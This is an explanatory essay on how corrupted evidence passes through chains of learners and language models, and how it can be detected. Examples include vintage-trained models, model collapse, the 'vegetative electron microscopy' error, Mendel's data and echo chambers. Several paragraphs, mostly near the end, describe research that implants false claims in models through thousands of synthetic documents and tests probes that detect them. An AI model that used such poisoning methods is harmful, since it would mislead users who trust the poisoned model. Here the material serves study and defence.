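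The historian also suspects that the etiquette books made the chat version more Victorian in outlook than the base model. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that conversational training distorts Talkie's knowledge. They tested whether models gave more probability to answers from writings of 1831–1930 than to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie's base model chose correctly 44.0% of the time and its chat version only 25.1%. But conversational training raised Talkie's recall in Luo and colleagues' test from 2.9% to 34.5% by the strict measure, presumably because the base model was not trained to answer questions. Researchers who want to know what the old texts support may therefore get different answers from the two versions.

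### Could one discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a proper test, in which the model would get the observations available before the theory and the requirement that its account be consistent, and would have to find principles similar to Einstein's.

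Testing a modern model on past discoveries tells us little, because its training data include the outcomes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. For each, the model had to pick which of two rival explanations was the conceptual reinterpretation. It was right 87% of the time when the names were left in and 48% when they were disguised, about the same as guessing. Disguising the names made no difference for relativity, where the model was always right, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) in the equations is recognisable whatever the quantities are called.

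Hla built GPT-1900 for this sort of test. He gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He concluded that the model was too small for real reasoning, but he reported some suggestive answers, such as that light is made up of definite quantities of energy.

There are several reasons to doubt that these were discoveries. According to the notes published with *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version that Hla trained on stricter data, the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900. He based the physics experiments on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which had further training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had proposed in 1900 that matter emits and absorbs energy in definite quantities. *GPT-1905*, a sister model trained on text up to 1905, learned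 about Planck's early work and the electron theory of Hendrik Lorentz, whose equations Einstein reinterpreted. An answer about quantities of energy might therefore come from training text about Planck's work.

The later training also introduced modern influence. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely. Hla then trained some versions by reinforcement, rewarding better answers. One of these, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was given the evidence for black-body radiation or radioactive decay and had to explain why its physics failed. It scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation. Choosing those experiments reveals part of the answer, because physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and did not know which would overturn their theories.

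To test whether a model could arrive at the idea that the Earth moves, De Bernardis trained a very small one on books from which he had removed astronomy and references to the Earth's motion, and then on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other Earth-centred writers. He had it complete each of 112 sentence openings 15 times. About 3% of the completions stated that the Earth moves, compared with 4% before the second stage of training. Almost all the model's writing was only partly coherent, and it never developed the idea into a theory. Some of the general books were fairly recent, so the filter may have missed a few modern phrases.

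Talkie's most convincing success, a more modest one, was in writing Python, a programming language invented some sixty years after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues showed it a few example programs and asked it to write new ones. It could write single lines and make small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Its old books contained the idea of undoing an operation, and the examples supplied everything else.

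No vintage model has yet clearly reached a major later discovery. This doesn't show that one couldn't, because today's vintage models are also poor at much easier tasks. Levine and colleagues planned a larger vintage model for the summer of 2026.

### When pupils become teachers

In most of these cases, the people who made the mistakes taught the learner directly. Knowledge usually passes through many learners, each of whom teaches the next.

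Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied a chain of perfectly rational learners in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). Each learner hears what the previous one says, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible belief, and adopts one at random according to those probabilities. She then tells the next learner things based on that belief. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain converges to the learners' shared prior, meaning the probabilities they gave to the possible beliefs before hearing anything.

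Suppose a village's first church stood on the south bank of the river. The ground is drier on the north bank, so the villagers' prior is 80% for "north" and 20% for "south". An eyewitness tells one child where it stood, the child grows up and tells another, and so on. In one telling out of ten, the speaker or the hearer mixes up the banks.

A child who hears "south" should give it a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. One who hears "north" should give "south" a probability of 3%. The chance that the child believes the truth is 63% in the first generation, 43% in the second and 23% in the fifth, and by the tenth it has fallen to about the prior of 20%. If the church had stood on the north bank, the tenth child would also have had about a 20% chance of believing "south", so by then the eyewitness's testimony has almost no effect on what the child believes.

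In the proof, P(h) is the prior probability of a belief h, P(d|h) is the probability that someone who holds h gives the account d, and P(h|d) is the hearer's confidence in h after hearing d.

1. If one generation holds each belief with its prior probability, accounts occur with probability P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h), summed over the beliefs.
2. The next generation then holds each belief with probability Σ P(h|d)P(d), summed over the accounts, which equals P(h).
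3. So the prior reproduces itself. As long as any belief can eventually turn into any other, the chain approaches it from every starting point.

The result depends on learners choosing beliefs at random in this way. If each child adopted the more likely belief, she would believe whatever she was told, and the chance of "south" would settle at 50%.

Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky found something similar in people. They taught volunteers how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, then used each volunteer's answers to teach the next in a chain. Within nine learners, most chains had converged on a rule in which one length increased linearly with the other, even when the first volunteer had been taught the opposite rule or random pairs of lengths.

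Evidence from outside the chain can make learners more accurate. Suppose each child also digs for the church's foundations, and the dig points to the right bank nine times out of ten. If she gives the dig and the story equal weight, the long-run chance that she believes the truth rises from 20% to 57%. If she ignored the story, the chance would be 63%. The story lowers her accuracy because giving it equal weight treats it as 90% reliable, when the storyteller is right only 57% of the time.

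### Models trained on models

Language models now write a good deal of the text on the web, and later models learn from it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024) that this can make the later models worse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to write a new corpus, trained the next model on that corpus, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and the text eventually became repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

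Chance alone can start this. Suppose one in ten of a model's sentences about the first harvest gives the local newspaper's true figure of 100 tonnes, and the rest give the ministry's 150. The model writes 20 sentences about that harvest to train its successor. The chance that none of them gives the true figure is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If none does, no later model can recover the figure from the text.

If the true figure survives, its share may rise or fall in the next generation, but one of the two figures will eventually take over completely. The chance that the true one does is only 10%, its original share. Lowering the temperature made the chess model stronger than its teachers, but here it would make the result less accurate. At a temperature of 0.5, the first model would give the true figure in about 1% of its sentences instead of 10%.

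Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that nobody has to throw the old data away. In Shumailov's main experiments, each new corpus replaced the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each new corpus to all the earlier ones, including the original. For a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error after n generations is at most

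1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation. Their experiments with language models and image models agreed, in that performance stopped getting worse when they kept the old data.

Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues have since argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of generated text can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. This is a milder kind of collapse than the repetitive text about jackrabbits that Shumailov's model produced, so the two results don't contradict each other.

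Keeping the original corpus protects later models from losing what was in it, but does not correct errors that were there from the start, because these proofs measure error against the original data. Ninety per cent of the original sentences about the harvest were false, and that proportion stays the same if a developer preserves them all.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

Researchers can sometimes trace a single mistake from its origin into a language model. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology described how the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which refers to no real technique, got into scientific papers and language models.

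The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have begun with 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read straight across the two-column pages, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. Decades later the phrase turned up in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a separate accident. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique.

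Snoswell and colleagues gave language models extracts from the old papers to continue. GPT-2 did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and so did later models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers think the most likely source is Common Crawl. By then Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. One publisher defended the phrase before issuing a correction.

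They could trace this error because few people would independently arrive at such an odd phrase, although the Persian dot shows that it can happen. Most inherited errors are much harder to trace. If the same software had misread a harvest of 100 tonnes as 160, the models would have repeated the number, and nobody would have had a reason to look for its source.

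## How can a learner tell that its evidence is corrupt?

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is easy to spot as an error because it is meaningless. A false report of a 150-tonne harvest looks like a true one, so a learner can detect it only by testing it. Several tests are available, but a careful liar can defeat most of them.

### Records that contradict one another

Harvested grain has to go somewhere. In any year,

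harvest = grain milled + grain shipped out + seed kept for sowing + losses + increase in stocks

Suppose the mill ground the whole first harvest, and a tonne of grain makes three-quarters of a tonne of flour. The mill's books will show 75 tonnes of flour. The 150 tonnes of grain announced in the ministry's bulletin would have made 112.5, so anyone who compares the books with the bulletin will find that a third of the announced grain is missing. If the ministry answers that it shipped the rest to the capital, the railway's records should show 50 tonnes of freight.

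This test needs at least two records of connected things, including one that the ministry overlooked. It catches careless liars but can't detect a falsehood that officials have carried through all the records, as when they altered the mill and freight books to match the bulletin. A contradiction also doesn't show which record is wrong, since the miller might have under-reported his flour to avoid tax.

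### Numbers that fit too well

False numbers can look suspicious even if they contradict nothing. The best-known dispute is about the pea experiments of Gregor Mendel, the monk who founded genetics. He grew about 29,000 plants between 1856 and 1863. His theory predicted, for example, three round seeds for every wrinkled one, and he counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled. In 1936 the English statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Mendel's counts, taken together, were closer to the predictions than we would expect by chance.

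Fisher used the chi-square statistic, which adds up

(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

over all the categories. If the theory is right and the counts are honest, chance alone should make the total roughly equal to the number of independent comparisons. Fisher had 84 comparisons, but the total was only 41.6. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, report his conclusion that honest experiments would fit better only about 7 times in 100,000. When they simulated the experiments a million times, they got about 2 in 100,000.

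Fisher also noticed that some of the counts agreed with a prediction that was slightly wrong. Mendel wanted to know which plants with a dominant trait, such as purple flowers, would always pass it on. He grew ten offspring from each plant and classed it as pure if all ten had the trait. A mixed plant has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of passing this test, so Mendel should have classed about 222 of 600 plants as pure. He overlooked this, expected 200, and reported 201. Fisher suspected an assistant who knew what Mendel expected.

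*Mendel's pea crosses* (Ellis, Hofer and colleagues, 2019) defends Mendel on several grounds. Two of the experiments, with nearly identical results of 72 to 28 and 71 to 29, may have used the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have counted them as independent. Mendel also probably didn't have exactly ten offspring from every plant, because some seeds fail to grow. This helps Mendel only if he sowed spare seeds and examined more than ten offspring. If he sowed only ten, failed seeds would have left him with fewer offspring to examine, and more mixed plants would have passed as pure.

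Their answer to the main charge is weaker. In a later version of Fisher's analysis, 84 comparisons gave a total of 48.9. Ellis and colleagues add four plants that Mendel had described separately, which brings the total to about 90 for 88 comparisons, as chance would predict. But by the formula above, those four plants contribute about 41 of the 90, and Mendel had picked them from some 500 plants as examples of extreme results. Ellis and colleagues reply, correctly, that the plants he printed as ordinary examples weren't a random selection either, but this doesn't make the extreme ones representative.

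The close fit between Mendel's data and the ratios he expected does not prove fraud. Pires and Branco show that a systematic unconscious bias could explain it, and Fisher himself had suggested as a student that Mendel might have counted doubtful plants on the side he favoured. Mendel's theory was also broadly right, so even when a test of this kind detects that somebody has adjusted the data, the conclusion may still be true.

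The ministry's figures would pass Fisher's test, because multiplying real harvests by 1.5 preserves their natural ups and downs, but they might fail a different one. If villages weigh their grain in whole tonnes, every village figure the ministry publishes will be a multiple of 1.5. Only about a third of honest figures in whole and half tonnes would be multiples of 1.5, so the chance that ten villages' honest figures would all be is about one in 59,000. Rounding the figures to the nearest tonne would remove most of this trace.

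### Missing records and shared wording

A corpus can also be suspicious because of what it leaves out. Suppose 2% of readers' letters to newspapers in comparable districts complain about the price of bread. If the local paper has printed 300 letters without one such complaint, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. This test depends on knowing what an honest newspaper would print. A dishonest editor can pass it by printing a few harmless complaints, and an honest editor might fail it by leaving out letters about bread because they seem dull.

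Shared wording can show that apparently separate sources have one author, which is how Waight and colleagues found state-scripted text across the Chinese web. Close agreement between measurements can show this too. If scales are accurate to about 2%, honest records of roughly 150 tonnes from the ministry, the mill and the railway should differ by a few tonnes. If all three records are exactly 150 tonnes, they were probably not weighed separately, although an honest clerk might have reconciled them. A liar can avoid both signs by rewording each document and adding small discrepancies. Language models have made the rewording easy, and *Believe It or Not* used 40,000 varied documents for each false claim.

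### Predictions and outside checks

The villager who believes the harvest was 150 tonnes expects it to feed 600 people for a year. If 600 people rely on it, the 100 tonnes in the barns will run out after eight months. A learner can discover a falsehood this way by testing predictions about something the ministry doesn't write, but correctly predicting next year's bulletin would not help.

The ministry can blame thieves for the shortage. If thieves take that much grain in one year out of ten, the excuse is plausible the first time, but the chance of three such years in a row is one in a thousand if the thefts in different years are unrelated. This test is less likely to expose false claims about the distant past. Bruno could believe all his life that his country never invaded its neighbour, and never make a plan that fails because of that belief.

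An outside check is more direct. Suppose the district's 50 barns hold an average of 2 tonnes each, but the ministry's figure implies 3. If the amounts have a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the average of 16 randomly chosen barns will be within half a tonne of the true average about 95% of the time. This is enough to reject the ministry's figure.

If officials falsify only some records, the learner needs more checks. When a tenth of the records are false, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks need to be random because a ministry that chooses which barns visitors see can fill those barns. Even with random checks, the ministry can tamper with the scales.

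### Do lies give themselves away?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, thinks that liars usually underestimate the risk of being caught. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, he argues that each fact is connected to many others, so one lie often requires more. Someone who invents a business trip may have to invent a client, and then a reason nobody can telephone his boss. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a geologist who is falsely told that a pebble came from a particular beach might recognize the lie at once, from signs the liar had never heard of.

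The sequel, *Dark Side Epistemology*, discusses someone who picks up a pebble in a driveway and claims to have found it on a beach. Yudkowsky reports that a geologist corrected him by explaining that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so a geologist couldn't tell the difference, though one could recognise a pebble from a mountain. He treats the correction as more evidence that outsiders don't know what experts can detect, but it also means that this lie would have succeeded.

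Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every lie can be detected, and he points out that some connections are far too weak to use as evidence. The gravity of a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, which is too little for any astronomer to work out whether the penny landed heads or tails.

When records are strongly connected, a lie can fail because there are too many of them to alter. If officials have to alter 300 documents and have a 1% chance of overlooking each one, the chance that they overlook none is only 5%. Even if they do overlook one, somebody has to read it and realise that it matters. A learner that has only the corpus faces a further difficulty, because the way mills work connects the harvest with the amount of flour, but connects the *record* of the harvest with the *record* of the flour only if people wrote both honestly.

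A liar can also change what people believe about the connections. Yudkowsky gives the example of creationists, who he says misrepresent first particular facts, then the theory of evolution, and then what scientists mean by a "theory". The ministry could use the same method if it couldn't alter the mill's books. Schoolbooks might teach that a tonne of grain makes half a tonne of flour instead of three-quarters. People would then expect a harvest of 150 tonnes to produce 75 tonnes of flour, which is what the mill's books show.

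### When agreement is evidence of truth

Many philosophers have held that coherence among beliefs is a sign that they are true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. It can be a very good sign in favourable conditions. Suppose the harvest could have been any of ten sizes, all equally likely. Each source gives the right size 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. A single report of 150 tonnes has a 40% chance of being right. If a second source independently gives the same figure, the chance rises to 80%, and with a third it rises to 96%. Agreement is such strong evidence here because the sources would seldom make the same mistake, even though each is wrong more often than right.

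Agreement counts as evidence only if the sources are independent, since copies add nothing, and at least slightly reliable. If all three choose figures at random, the chance stays at 10% even when they agree. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* defines coherence as a property that, other things being equal, raises our confidence in information from independent and partially reliable sources.

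Even with such sources, a more coherent story isn't always more believable. Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, conclude that no way of ranking stories by coherence can ensure that greater coherence justifies greater confidence when everything else is equal. In an invented example of the difficulty, two stories each make three claims, and each story has a 5% chance of being entirely true before anyone testifies.

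| Number of false claims | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 0% | 70% |
| Three | 65% | 5% |

Three independent witnesses now each confirm one claim. If a witness is ten times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one, the chance that the whole story is true rises to 62% for the first story and 65% for the second. If a witness is only twice as likely, the chances are 18% and 15%. Which story is more believable therefore depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so no ranking by coherence alone can be right in both cases.

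Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. Defenders of coherence have tried to avoid both results, but these disputes concern independent sources. A ministry that writes every record can make the records agree regardless of the size of the harvest, so their agreement is no evidence of how large it was.

Such a ministry must still keep its records consistent, make them vary as real harvests do, and fit them to whatever readers can find out for themselves, such as the weight of a sack and how long the flour lasts. Its safest lies are therefore about things readers never handle or act on, such as the harvest in a distant province.

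### Warnings that disarm criticism

Sources can also prepare people to reject contrary evidence. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear other views, from echo chambers, where people may hear them but have learned to distrust everyone outside. Bruno was in a bubble until he saw the schoolbooks from across the border, which gave him a reason to doubt. If his teachers had warned him that the neighbouring country forges its history books, he would have been in an echo chamber, and the same books might have made him surer of what he had learned. Nguyen thinks people may have to rebuild their whole system of beliefs to escape an echo chamber.

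Begby's evidential preemption, which protected Johnny's prejudice about girls and mathematics, explains how a warning can have this effect. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) starts from the idea that if we are justified in believing what someone tells us, we are also justified in assuming that she has considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. If she mentions that others will disagree, we can assume that she has taken their view into account. Begby concludes in his book chapter of the same name that the later disagreement loses its force because the hearer has already allowed for it.

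Suppose the villager is 90% confident that the ministry is honest, and a foreign newspaper reports that the ministry inflates its figures. He thinks the newspaper is eight times as likely to print this if it is true as if it is false. The odds that the ministry is honest fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 8, a probability of 53%.

Now suppose the ministry had warned him that the newspaper would attack its figures whether or not they were true. If he believes the warning, he considers the report equally likely either way and stays at 90%. He may even give the ministry credit for predicting the attack. If he thinks an honest ministry was twice as likely as a dishonest one to predict it, the newspaper's criticism raises his confidence to 95%.

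Giving the ministry credit for predicting the attack is a mistake, because a ministry that had falsified its figures could have predicted it at least as easily. It's less clear whether the villager should have accepted the warning at all. The ministry could weigh the grain, but that doesn't make it an authority on why foreign editors print what they do. *Against Evidential Preemption* (2026) accepts that people often use this tactic, but disputes Begby's account of how it should affect a hearer.

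People inside an echo chamber may still be reasoning well. In *Echoes of covid misinformation*, Levy argues that it is rational to adjust our beliefs to those of the people around us, and that echo chambers are therefore not to blame for disagreements over the pandemic, even if they caused them. The villager has no general way to tell a false warning from a true one by its form, since honest doctors also warn patients about quacks.

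### Suspecting too much

Rejecting anything suspicious can harm a learner as much as believing everything. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 sources are corrupt, and a test flags 90% of corrupt sources and 10% of honest ones.

1. The test flags 18 of the 20 corrupt sources.
2. It also flags 98 of the 980 honest ones.
3. Of the 116 flagged sources, only 18 are corrupt, or about 16%.

A learner that discards every flagged source will throw away more than five honest sources for each corrupt one. If it adds a second test that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 16 corrupt sources and 10 honest ones will fail both, so 62% of the sources that fail both are corrupt. Where corruption is common, one test may be enough. If 300 of the 1,000 sources were corrupt, 79% of the flagged ones would be corrupt.

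Running many tests and acting on any failure produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 5% of honest sources, 64% of those sources will fail at least one. Ellis and colleagues similarly point out, in Mendel's defence, that an experimental result with a probability of 1.4% will occur at least once in six experiments about 8% of the time.

In the extreme case, a learner treats all contrary evidence as planted. A villager who is certain that the ministry always lies will dismiss an accurate flood warning. If he weighs the grain in the barn and finds that a bulletin was right, he may decide that officials filled the barn to fool him. His suspicion is as hard to correct as blind trust because he can explain away any result.

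### Uncensored news in Beijing

Even a learner that can check its evidence against outside sources may not do so. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to software that could reach websites blocked in China. About half of the students who received only the software ever activated it, despite repeated reminders, while 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a video site at the same time activated the subscription within a week. Of the students who actively used the software, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

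The researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing the blocked news sites, which had little effect. Over the next two months they gave four quizzes, with answers that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Those with the software began to spend an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, and most of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. About 23% of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

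The reading made the students more knowledgeable about events that the Chinese media had censored, more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that they were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. Across all the outcomes, however, the median student moved only from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

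Chen and Yang think the others didn't look mainly because they underestimated how valuable the foreign news would be. They also cite an experiment by Benjamin Enke, who found that people form biased beliefs because they neglect missing information. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look. Lack of suspicion doesn't seem to be the reason. In the first survey, about 69% of the students would not say that they completely trusted the central government, and the figure was nearly the same when they could answer without revealing their individual opinion, so fear probably hadn't distorted it much.

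These students attended selective universities, and other people might respond differently. A foreign newspaper is also a weaker check than weighing grain, because it has its own errors and interests. But the surveys tested knowledge of actual events as well as opinions, so the students did learn facts the censors had hidden.

### Can a language model notice?

A language model has more trouble applying these tests to its own training because it usually can't go back to the documents. It may also keep no record of where a claim came from, as with the tagged definitions that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested. A developer who keeps the corpus can search it for copied wording, missing subjects and suspicious numbers. The finished model mostly has only what it absorbed, so the test it can most readily use is to look for contradictions.

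In the 2025 experiments in *Believe It or Not*, looking for contradictions did little to weaken most of the implanted claims, though a model could still identify the false law of gravity as an error. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, because gravity is strongly connected to much of what a model learns about physics.

The stricter probes in that study did better, but the researchers had trained them on claims they already knew to be false. A developer who didn't know which claims someone had planted would need a trusted set of examples, and probes trained on these might miss a different kind of falsehood. Training can also weaken the internal signs of disbelief, as Sutradhar and Roger found in 2026 with claims inside their special tag.

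The models in these experiments had to judge the claims by reading and reasoning. Tools could give a model other evidence, depending on the subject. A short program is enough to show that a(b + c) = ab + c, a rule Krestnikov taught to small models, is false. If a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the left side is 14 and the right side is 10. A web search is less dependable, because the falsehood may have spread online too. This may be why blocking suspect sites made so little difference to how often Claude agreed with Kremlin-aligned claims.

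To check the harvest, a model would need a measurement from the district, such as a reading from a scale that the ministry doesn't control. A calculator or a search engine can't weigh the grain. It would also help if the model could choose what to measure. The ministry that reprinted only the two worst trials of the new seed could mislead anyone who relied on its selection, but a learner that planted its own plots would see all the results. Similarly, officials can prepare the barns they expect an inspector to visit, but if the inspector chooses at random, they would have to fill every barn to be prepared.
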